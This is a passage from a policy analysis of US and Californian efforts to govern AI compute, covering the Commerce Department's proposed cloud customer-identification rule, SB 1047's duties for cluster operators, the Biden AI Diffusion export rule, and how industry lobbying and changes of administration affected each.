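Groups other than the firms that would pay for the checks also objected. The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer group, saw a threat to free speech (*Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk*, 2024). The Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, pointed to drawbacks in identity checks and explained how to make the exemption workable (*IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*, 2024).

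Microsoft had endorsed know-your-customer rules for AI in 2023, but it asked Commerce to narrow this proposal. Friedman (2024) reports in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that the company's filing urged Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and collect only the most useful data. Microsoft's 2023 offer concerned powerful models in licensed data centres, whereas Commerce proposed to check foreign customers of every size, so the filing was not simply a reversal. But the offer had left open who would collect and hold customers' data, and Microsoft objected to how the draft rule settled that question. Friedman also reports, in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, that Amazon's cloud business raised security concerns.

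Microsoft wanted the duties cut back, and the Chamber, whose members include global cloud companies, asked for relief for small providers. Stigler's theory would predict that the largest providers would favour a rule that hurt small competitors most. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition predicted that this rule would do so, since large companies would eventually find ways to comply while small ones struggled. Foreign rivals probably explain why the large companies still objected, because an advantage over small American hosts is worth little to a company that expects to lose European customers.

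### Which objections had merit

Nearly all the industry filings doubted that identity checks would stop hackers, who can use stolen identities or take over a legitimate customer's account. They relied on a September 2023 report in which the president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee concluded that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. However, the committee is made up of industry executives, and it acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the alternatives. It also left room for identity checks later, once there was a framework of best practice. The evidence therefore showed that the Commerce Department had not proved its case, but it did not establish the Chamber's claim that such checks are ineffective.

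The objection is much weaker for AI training. Someone with a stolen payment card can rent a server for an afternoon, but not 60,000 advanced chips for three months. A contract of that size already involves negotiation, credit checks and a named company, although that company may be a front for someone else.

The critics were right that Commerce's low estimate of the rule's cost was implausible. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that more than 17,000 firms work in data processing and web hosting, the official category it thought fitted the rule best. At $93,000 each, they would pay about $1.6 billion a year. One of the coalition's members estimated that a small company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a programme. The coalition also made a poor comparison between Commerce's figure of $39 and a survey in which banks spent $500 to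 $4,500 on each customer review. A bank's review may take months and covers far more than a cloud account's name and address. The Chamber itself said that the government should not compare the two industries, because banks have worldwide standards for identity checks and cloud companies have none. Even for banks, US regulators had withdrawn a know-your-customer rule that they proposed in 1998.

In response, Commerce said a small provider could adopt a simpler programme and an American reseller could use its supplier's programme. It refused to exempt small firms altogether because it said hackers would then use those firms.

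*Privacy.* Commerce said that providers would not have to verify American customers. But a provider has to check everyone to know who is foreign, and the draft required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American. The critics were right that this was a contradiction. Commerce had limited the harm to privacy by leaving out national identity numbers and restricting access to the records, and it believed that many providers already collected most of the data. Its answer on European privacy law was weak because it asserted that the data was either unprotected or covered by an exemption, without showing which.

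*Foreign competitors.* The Chamber feared that the rule would revive European suspicion of American surveillance. The EU's Court of Justice had already struck down two successive arrangements for transatlantic data transfers, in 2015 and 2020, and some governments wanted to keep sensitive data away from American cloud companies. An American rule requiring providers to keep files on foreign customers would have strengthened their case. The risk was plausible, but neither the Chamber nor the eleven associations estimated how many customers might leave. Supporters could reply that Commerce had already excluded foreign subsidiaries, and that losing some of the customers who wanted to avoid being identified would do no harm.

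The critics' best argument was that the draft's AI definitions were vague. The draft covered any large model that could "aid or automate aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity", which describes almost any capable model. Commerce promised to publish technical conditions later as "interpretive rules", which an agency can issue without asking for public comment. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that conditions that determine who must file a report are binding law, so the Administrative Procedure Act required Commerce to take comments on them. Commerce had called the conditions a "binding interpretation", which helped the coalition's case.

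The draft also required information that providers do not usually have, such as a customer's training methods and security practices. The Chamber added that a law on stored communications generally forbids cloud companies from disclosing customers' records without legal process or consent.

Here the Chamber offered a workable alternative. A provider would report a foreign customer only if it used a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations, on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. Providers can see all of this without looking at customers' code. The time limit would exclude companies that reach the total slowly through ordinary use, but it would also let a developer easily avoid being reported by stretching its training run to four months. Commerce could have closed that gap with a longer period. The offer fits Egan and Heim's forecast that firms would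 accept a narrow duty based on billing records.

*Resellers.* The company that owns the servers often does not know the final customer, and resellers guard their customer lists because a supplier could use them to sell directly. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also asked when a firm that builds its own product on rented servers stops being a reseller, which the draft left unclear. Better definitions would have solved much of the problem, but exempting resellers would not have worked, because hackers use foreign resellers to avoid leaving their names with the main provider. Commerce admitted it did not know how many such resellers there were.

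Commerce never published a final rule, so its replies to the critics are mostly those it had already given in the proposal.

### Why the rule stalled

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, but not Executive Order 13984, which he had signed himself. That March he extended the national emergency on cyberattacks for a year, and the White House (2025) listed Executive Order 13984 among the steps taken under it. He extended the emergency again in March 2026, and the notice in the Federal Register (2026) also lists Executive Order 13984 and records only Executive Order 14110 as revoked.

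The order to propose identity checks is therefore still in force, but it sets no deadline for Commerce to finish the rule. AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version is known to have followed. If Commerce resumed work on the rule, it would have to find another legal basis for the AI reports and the checks by foreign resellers, or remove both requirements.

Industry pressure explains little of the first delay. Commerce took 28 months to turn the 21 comments it received in 2021, many of them supportive, into a proposal. It published the proposal three months after Biden's AI order, which suggests that the White House's priorities determined the timing.

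The delay during the nearly nine months between the close of comments and Trump's return is harder to explain. The Biden administration wanted the rule and had time to finish at least the identity checks if it had separated them from the AI reports, as the industry asked. The filings gave it reasons to hesitate, including an implied threat of litigation from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which listed the grounds on which a court might strike the rule down. But any agency would need months to work through 522 comments and fix a definition as loose as the one for AI models. Commerce has not said publicly which of these delayed the rule.

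The change of administration explains the end of the AI reports. Trump revoked Biden's entire order, including many parts unrelated to cloud companies, so the companies' objections are not needed to explain the revocation. The outcome also differs from what the industry had requested. The Chamber wanted Trump's order revised or rescinded and was willing to accept narrower AI reports. Trump kept his own order and removed the legal basis for the reports.

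If lobbying made a difference, it was most likely to the identity checks, which did not become law even though their legal authority survived 2025. The 2024 comments gave a new administration ready-made arguments for shelving them. The comments could plausibly have influenced the decision, but no document or statement connects the two, and an administration that favoured lighter regulation might have shelved the rule anyway.

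### Controlling cloud access through export law

Congress has considered another way to limit foreign customers' use of American compute. Export controls can stop Nvidia from shipping a chip to China, but BIS has generally treated renting out time on a chip as a service, not an export. A Chinese company may therefore be able to rent chips abroad that it cannot buy.

The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by the Republican representative Mike Lawler, would close this gap by adding "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which BIS controls exports. The term covers a foreigner's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, including through a cloud service. BIS could then require a licence when such use posed a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, for example because the customer might train a model that helped to make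 weapons of mass destruction.

The House of Representatives passed a first version by voice vote in September 2024, but the Senate did not act before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Supporters in both parties presented it as closing a loophole in the chip controls. Cloud companies have more to lose from it than chip makers, since they can earn money from customers who are barred from buying chips. A licence requirement could end that business, while an identity check would only require the companies to record who those customers are.

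The bill would only authorize BIS to impose duties on providers by export rule, without the open comment period that produced 522 submissions in 2024. In substance it is closer to what the Chamber had requested, because BIS could target licence requirements at particular countries and the most advanced chips. But a provider that needed a licence to serve Chinese customers would first have to identify them, including those that rent through a subsidiary or front company, so much of the identification work would return, though for fewer accounts.

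## California's duties for operators of large computing clusters

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in California on 7 February 2024, nine days after the Commerce Department published its proposed cloud rule for comment. Most of the public argument was about AI developers, whom the bill would have made responsible for preventing catastrophic harm from their largest models. A much shorter part of the bill would have required companies that operate large computing clusters to check their customers, as the Commerce proposal would have done for cloud providers.

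These cluster duties were closer to the scheme Egan and Heim had suggested than the federal proposal was. They applied to both American and foreign customers, but only to those who used enough compute to train a frontier model. The bill therefore tested whether the industry would accept customer checks once they were limited to a few very large accounts.

### Which clusters and customers the bill covered

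The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that

- were connected by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second,
- had a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and
- could be used for training AI.

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same two figures when it required companies to report large clusters to the federal government. The order counted only machines in a single data centre. California left that condition out, so an operator could not avoid the duties by spreading a connected cluster across several buildings.

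The bill did not specify a number format for measuring a cluster's capacity, and the choice of format could decide whether the bill covered a cluster. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 60,000 H100s, the size in Heim and colleagues' estimate, would have a capacity of 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁰ at 8 bits, which is above it.

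An operator's duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A cluster of the minimum size covered by these duties, running at 40% of its peak, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A cluster half that size would take 58 days, which is still practical, but its operator would have no duties.

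The $100 million condition would also have narrowed the bill as computing became cheaper. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would need about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost more than $100 million only at prices above about $1.44 an hour. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) acknowledged that legislators might have to revise the figure if prices fell. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the cost threshold.

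The bill also didn't set a period for counting a customer's computing use, although the US Chamber of Commerce had suggested one for the federal rule. A provider might therefore have had to check a company that reached the threshold by running a popular chatbot for a year.

### What an operator had to do

Under the final text, an operator had to obtain each such customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number. It then had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. The operator had to repeat these checks before each further job of that size. It also had to log the IP addresses from which the customer used the cluster, keep its records for seven years and show them to the state's Attorney General on request.

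A cloud company already collects most of this information when it signs a contract worth $100 million. Only assessing the customer's intentions required judgement. The operator did not have to send the government regular reports, which the federal proposal would have required.

The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. The bill did not say when the operator had to do so. In Heim and colleagues' terms, operators would have been record keepers and verifiers, able to act as enforcers but not clearly required to. However, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an order.

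A company that trained models on its own machines had no customers to check, but the bill's developer duties would still have applied to it. An earlier draft had excluded "a computing cluster" from the definition of a developer. The Assembly committee worried that OpenAI could buy a cluster, train a model on it and claim the exclusion, so it rewrote the definition.

### How the duties changed between February and August

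Wiener's original bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), already contained the customer checks. It also required cluster operators to publish a uniform price list and barred them from unlawfully discriminating between customers.

| Duty or penalty | Introduced (February) | Amended (June and July) | Final (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
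| Assess the customer's purpose | Does it intend to "deploy" a covered model? | Does it intend to "train" one? | Same as July |
| Repeat the checks | Every year | Before each job large enough to train a covered model | Same as July |
| Be able to shut down | "Full shutdown" in an emergency | Resources used for the customer's models | Same as July |
| Publish uniform prices | Yes | Yes, with discounts allowed for public bodies and research | Removed |
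| Show records on request | To a new Frontier Model Division or the Attorney General | Same as February | To the Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of developing the model, then 30% | 10% of the cost of the compute used to train it, then 30% | $50,000, then $100,000, up to $10 million for related violations |

The Assembly committee changed "deploy" to "train" in June, when it also added the rules on repeat checks and shutdown. This made the assessment much more practical, because a provider can recognise a large training run more easily than it can tell which finished model a customer is running.

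The penalties were cut the most. Under the California Legislature's July text, a cluster operator could have faced a $10 million penalty for a first violation involving a model that used $100 million of compute. The final text capped the penalty at $50,000, which is 200 times smaller and trivial for a company with a customer of that size. The Attorney General could still have sought damages.

The final version also let operators ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of a named person's. This partly addressed the privacy objection and kept the check in place.

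### Who objected to the cluster duties

Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns about the bill. Meta focused on developers' liability and on models that anyone can download. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia were less visible. None of the five appears to have made the cluster duties its main public complaint, so the best evidence of the industry's position comes from trade associations.

In an August letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, a coalition called the customer checks "intrusive and unreasonable" and objected that operators would have to collect personal data and predict what customers intended to do. It also attacked the shutdown requirement as a "kill switch". But the letter still quoted the word "deploy", which the Assembly had replaced in June. The objection about prediction was a good one in February but considerably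 weaker by August, when an operator only had to judge whether a customer renting a frontier-sized cluster meant to train a frontier-sized model.

Other objections were to the bill as a whole. In May, a coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), another technology association, argued that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. For customer checks, that argument is hard to reconcile with the Chamber's April request that Commerce drop or narrow the federal programme.

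Anthropic (2024) made the most specific request, asking the Assembly in July to delete both the customer checks and the uniform prices. It argued that the checks duplicated "existing federal requirements" and had little to do with developers' safety practices. Commerce had only proposed its checks at the time, and they covered only foreign customers, so Anthropic's claim that the checks were duplicates was wrong or at least premature. Its objection to uniform prices was better founded, since they would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in both clauses, because it rents its compute from Google and Amazon, which are also its investors.

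Supporters gave different reasons for the two clauses. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), Wiener presented the customer checks as a way to keep compute from malicious actors and hostile states. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted the price rules because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and could favour the AI companies they had invested in. In response to complaints about cost, the Assembly committee said the bill as a whole was "not onerous" and affected only the most expensive models.

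The August amendments removed the requirement to publish a price list. In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the bill's supporters explained that startups and larger companies had warned of unintended consequences. This is unusually direct evidence that companies' objections removed a duty on cluster operators, though the duty concerned competition more than safety. The customer checks stayed in the bill. Anthropic wrote in its August letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that legislators had not addressed its concern about these checks, but that the burden would probably be manageable.

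Egan and Heim's forecast that firms would accept a narrow duty was only moderately accurate. Trade associations opposed the checks even though they applied to only a few huge customers, but the one frontier developer that had asked for the checks to be deleted did not treat them as a reason to reject the bill.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final bill 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day. Opposition had grown, and some of it came from outside industry. A letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the August amendments but still found substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

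Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he referred only once to companies that provide computing power, when describing whom the bill would bind, and he did not object to the customer checks, the records or the shutdown requirement. He mainly criticised the bill for singling out models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

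Newsom's criticism of compute thresholds applied indirectly to cluster operators, because their duties depended on the same threshold. But his examples concerned the risks of models, and nothing in his veto message suggests that he would have signed the bill if Wiener had removed the cluster duties.

### What the successor laws kept

Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to advise on rules for frontier AI. Their final report, in June 2025, focused on transparency, whistleblower protection and the reporting of dangerous incidents.

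Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began as a much smaller measure. The *Senate Judiciary Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) describes a March version with only whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 1047 had also proposed. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). Wiener added duties for developers that summer, after the experts had reported, and Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

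New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
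| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No; the June 2025 text had one |
| Yearly independent audit of developers | Yes | No | No |
| Developers report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Within 72 hours |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum civil penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
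| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cluster operators check customers and keep records | Yes | No | No |
| Cluster operators can shut down customers' models | Yes | No | No |

Both laws still use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models, although Newsom had criticised thresholds of this kind. Their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither law keeps the duties on compute providers, and no state is known to have reintroduced them in 2026.

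### Why the customer checks disappeared

Despite industry resistance, the customer checks stayed in SB 1047 through every round of amendments, including the August round that removed the price list. Legislators approved the checks twice in the final votes. Companies may have helped bring about the much lower penalties, but no public explanation connects that change to a particular request.

The expert report does not fully explain why SB 53 left out the cluster duties either. Wiener announced the smaller bill in February 2025, before the experts had published even a draft, and the bill had no cluster duties in March, three months before the final report. He might have anticipated their advice. But the report better explains why he later restored some of the developers' duties, since these closely followed its recommendations. Customer checks were not among its main concerns.

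The March version also dropped nearly all of SB 1047's duties for developers, so Wiener had not singled out the cluster operators. After a veto and a long public fight, he started again with the parts that had attracted the least opposition. Anthropic had advised something similar in July 2024, when it blamed much of the opposition on provisions outside the bill's "safety core", including the customer checks. Resistance to the whole bill probably helped indirectly to get those checks removed, but Wiener is not known to have confirmed this.

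The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 kept some of SB 1047's most contested ideas, including the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and penalties of up to $30 million, but it left out customer checks. Its sponsors were evidently willing to fight the industry over developers' duties, so the omission suggests that even supporters of strict regulation had come to see the checks as secondary. They may also have wanted to avoid adding cloud companies to their opponents.

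The Commerce Department never finished its rule, so by late 2026 neither California nor the federal government required cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. This weakens the argument that the federal government was already handling the matter.

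## The US rule limiting AI chip exports by country

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule than the federal and Californian checks on who could rent American computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, limited where that computing power could be located by requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Earlier chip controls had covered China and several dozen other countries.

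BIS issued the interim final rule on 13 January. Companies had until 15 May to start complying and to send comments. President Trump took office between those dates.

### Three groups of countries

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 (1,000 trillion operations per second × 16 bits). Its TPP is the same with 8-bit numbers, which it processes twice as fast, so the measure avoided the ambiguity in California's definition of a cluster.

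| Group | Countries | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for companies based in the group, if they certify how they will use the chips |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland | Licences likely until a country reaches 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, then refused |
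| Third | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and about 20 others | Existing strict controls unchanged |

The law firm Perkins Coie put the country cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its country's cap by giving security assurances to the US government. A buyer in the second group could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted models whose weights anyone can download.

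### What approved companies could build, and what they owed

A company that wanted to build beyond the country caps could apply to become a "validated end user". BIS had opened a simpler version of this scheme to data centres in October 2024 and now split it in two.

National status gave each approved company its own allowance in a given country, rising from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 316,000 in 2027. BIS set these figures roughly a year behind the clusters it expected frontier developers to need. Universal status was for companies based in the first group, such as the big American cloud providers. It let them build anywhere outside the third group under a single authorisation, provided that they kept

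- no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country of the second group,
- no more than 25% in the second group as a whole, and
- no more than 50% outside the United States, if they were American.

An American cloud company with universal status and 100,000 identical chips would have to keep at least 50,000 of them in the United States. It could place up to 25,000 in the second group of countries, but no more than 7,000 in any one, so using the full allowance would take at least four countries, such as India, Poland, Brazil and Singapore. That would leave 25,000 for the 18 partner countries, because the 50% limit covers all chips abroad. To put 14,000 chips in India, the company would have to own at least 200,000 in total and keep at least half of them in the United States. A rival with a million chips could put 70,000 in India immediately, which is more than the standard cap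 for the whole country.

In return, an approved company would have taken on all four roles that Heim and colleagues proposed. As a securer, it would have had to protect its data centres to a standard based on FedRAMP High, which the US government uses for its own sensitive data, and pay for an outside assessment every year. The rule even forbade windows in the main server areas. As a record keeper, the company would have had to report twice a year how many chips it held and where. It would also have had to keep checking who used the chips, and it would have needed permission to train a closed model using more than 10²⁶ operations for a customer from outside the first group.

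BIS also warned all American cloud companies that if a customer with a parent company outside the first group wanted to train such a model, they should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. A year earlier, Commerce had proposed a customer check for almost every account. The warning revived that check for frontier training only, much as Egan and Heim had suggested.

### The case for the rule

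BIS pointed to credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. If the US restricts only China, smugglers can route chips through more than a hundred other countries, and officials may never learn of the shipments. With a worldwide licence requirement, officials would know where the chips go, while limits on quantity would keep the largest clusters in countries where theft and diversion are less likely. Ordinary users would lose little, since small orders needed no licence and people in the second group could still use American models over the internet.

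The rule's defenders also saw a chance to demand better security in exchange for access to AI chips while American firms dominate the market. The United States would lose that leverage once China made good alternatives. The Biden White House, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'*, wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the whole AI market. Anthropic supported the rule as a way to extend America's lead and keep China away from powerful AI infrastructure.

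This leverage exists only if China cannot supply AI chips to the countries where the United States limits exports. The rule's critics offered little evidence that China could. The Semiconductor Industry Association cited the overseas expansion of Alibaba and Huawei. That expansion shows that Chinese firms wanted foreign customers, but not that they had enough chips to serve them. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms had about 5% of the world's AI compute, which suggests that they had few chips to spare.

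*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, raised an objection that is harder to answer. It argued that the exemption for open models gave second-group countries a reason to build on those models, and that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released more of them than anyone else. These countries could therefore shift towards Chinese AI without buying Chinese chips.

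### What the companies said

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the rule before its release but failed to stop it, according to Fortune (2025). Five trade associations also wrote to the administration in December (CCIA, 2025). Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, was the most vocal opponent. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, he called the plan the worst technology idea any government had ever had (Glueck, 2024).

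The lobbying may have won the companies more time to comply. In early January, the leaked draft gave them 60 days, according to *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), and the final text gave them about 120. Under the 60-day deadline, they would have had to follow the rule from mid-March unless the new administration had acted sooner. The list of partner countries also shrank from 20 to 18, a late change that went against the companies.

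Nvidia rejected the whole rule on the day of its release and praised the first Trump administration's approach. Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States, and the rule threatened its foreign sales well beyond China. The company complained that BIS would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers. This was misleading, because the rule exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, except in the third group of countries.

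Oracle accepted controls on AI for weapons of mass destruction and on frontier models. Glueck suggested that the government find out who controls the largest clusters and who their customers are. But Oracle complained that BIS had regulated ordinary cloud computing, such as hospital systems and fraud detection, in order to control a few huge training runs.

Glueck (2025) rightly pointed out in *America Last* that, under the percentage limits, a company that installed more chips for gaming in Texas could send more chips to Brazil, although the risk in Brazil had not changed. The limits make more sense as a way to keep most American-owned compute in America, which was also one of BIS's aims. Glueck's claim that no foreign data centre could meet FedRAMP High was weaker. One FedRAMP High control does require data to stay under US jurisdiction, but BIS had asked only for security "consistent with"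 the standard, in a scheme designed for data centres abroad.

Later in February, Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* called instead for keeping the security standards and the restrictions on use, but removing the country caps and the second tier. Microsoft's main concern was that customers in Poland or India would hesitate to commit to a supplier that might run out of permitted chips.

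The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) filed the most detailed criticism in April. It noted that India and Luxembourg had the same cap, and that replacing a broken chip might count against the cap. Because of a separate BIS rule, a single chip could count several times as it moved between factories in different countries. The rule placed 19 NATO allies, more than half of the alliance, in the second group, though the association put the number at more than twenty. The association also feared that companies would try to shut out competitors by applying for more chips than they needed. BIS had partly guarded against this by requiring a purchase order with each application.

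| | Would keep | Main objections | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nothing named | Worldwide control of mainstream chips | Return to earlier policy |
| Oracle | Controls on weapons uses and frontier models | Regulation of ordinary cloud services, percentage limits, security standard | Withdraw the rule, consult, then propose a new one |
| Microsoft | Security standards and restrictions on use | Country caps, second-tier status | Simplify the rule |
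| Semiconductor Industry Association | Existing country groups for export controls | Caps, complexity, advantages for large cloud companies | Rethink the rule with industry's help |

The sharpest disagreement was over approved status. The association warned that it would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies. Its members sell chips and benefit from having many competing buyers. Microsoft wanted to keep the demanding standards for approval, which it could afford more easily than a small rival could. Stigler's theory predicts this behaviour, although a company can also sincerely want to stop smuggling. Oracle would also have qualified for approved status, but it considered the standards too expensive for commercial data centres.

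### Why BIS abandoned the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler instructed officials not to enforce it, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS promised to issue a regulation formalizing the rescission and, later, a replacement rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that BIS gave no timetable for the replacement and did not say what it would contain.

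BIS gave three reasons: the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association had made the first two arguments, and Microsoft had made the third. The announcement did not include the industry's favourite argument, that foreign customers would turn to China.

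The overlap in wording is weak evidence of influence, because companies also borrowed the government's wording. In April, for example, the association warned of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", quoting a White House fact sheet from January.

The same companies had made much the same case to Biden's officials and lost, so they probably needed the change of administration to succeed. Trump had signed an order on removing barriers to American AI leadership in his first week, and Kessler called the rule one of Biden's "ill-conceived and counterproductive" policies.

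However, the new administration dropped the worldwide system, which most of the industry opposed, but kept the controls on chips for China, which Oracle and the Semiconductor Industry Association said they supported in principle. It announced guidance to strengthen those controls on the same day. This selectiveness makes lobbying a more plausible cause here than in the case of Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked in full.

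Foreign governments' objections are a serious alternative explanation for the decision to drop the rule, since BIS cited diplomacy as a reason. Microsoft reported that Poland's leaders were asking why their country was in the second tier, though the company had its own reasons for passing this on. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia, also in the second tier, on the day of the announcement. If he wanted to offer chips in negotiations, he had good reason to remove fixed caps regardless of what the companies said.

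The new administration's aims best explain why BIS dropped the rule, and industry pressure probably contributed. Neither Microsoft nor Oracle got quite what it had asked for. BIS discarded the security standards along with the caps and did not begin the open consultation that Oracle wanted.

### From guidance to a new worldwide draft

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One was a policy statement on using advanced chips to train AI models. Another gave industry guidance on preventing diversion, the rerouting of chips to forbidden buyers. The third applied an existing ban on dealing in unlawfully made or exported goods to China's own advanced chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models.

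The policy statement mattered most to cloud companies, because BIS warned of possible consequences for letting Chinese AI models train or run on American chips. Providers therefore still had reason to investigate their customers. The abandoned rule had set the threshold for training runs of concern at 10²⁶ operations, but the announcement gave no number. The law firm Morrison Foerster concluded in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that BIS had demanded more diligence from companies while opening up exports to countries that the old rule would have limited.

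BIS sent a draft replacement to OMB for review on 26 February 2026. It would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Even close allies would have had to invest more in American data centres before they could buy large quantities, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026). The Biden rule had no such requirement, so the administration had drafted a rule that was in some ways harsher on allies than the one it had called burdensome.

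Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, after 15 days. The official notice gave no explanation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A US official told Freifeld (2026), a Reuters reporter, that the text "was always a draft and remains a draft". Reuters suggested that the plan may have been too burdensome, but no official is known to have given that reason.

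Companies or foreign governments may have objected, other agencies may have disagreed with Commerce, or officials may just have wanted to rewrite the text. OMB's meeting logs could show whether companies asked to meet its reviewers during those 15 days, but a direct call to the White House might leave no public record.

The withdrawal also delayed the formal end of Biden's rule. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the government's regulatory agenda had listed the withdrawn measure as rescinding "portions" of the 2025 framework, so BIS had evidently considered keeping some of it.

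Three days after the withdrawal, another part of the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete packages of American AI technology abroad. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the programme as separate from the withdrawn rule, so it should not be mistaken for the promised replacement.

### More freedom or more uncertainty?

The effect of the rescission depended on the customer's country. Companies selling to India, Poland and Switzerland returned to the earlier controls, under which ordinary sales of AI chips needed no licence. This clearly gave them more freedom, and it matched the Semiconductor Industry Association's request to rely on existing country groups.

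AI chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had already required licences since October 2023. Under the Biden rule, a company that wanted to install 20,000 chips there would probably have been approved if the country had room under its cap. A company planning 200,000 would have needed approved status and years of growth in its allowance. Without the rule, the larger project no longer faced that limit, but the smaller one lost a published cap it could plan around. Case-by-case decisions favour companies with access to officials in Washington, so the largest firms probably gained the most.

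Companies also gained time, since from May 2025 to March 2026 they could sell to much of the world without the caps. But data centres take years to plan, and Microsoft had argued against the rule on the grounds that customers needed confidence in future supplies. The 2026 draft revived that worry, this time for close allies as well, whereas the Biden rule had at least published its limits up to 2027.

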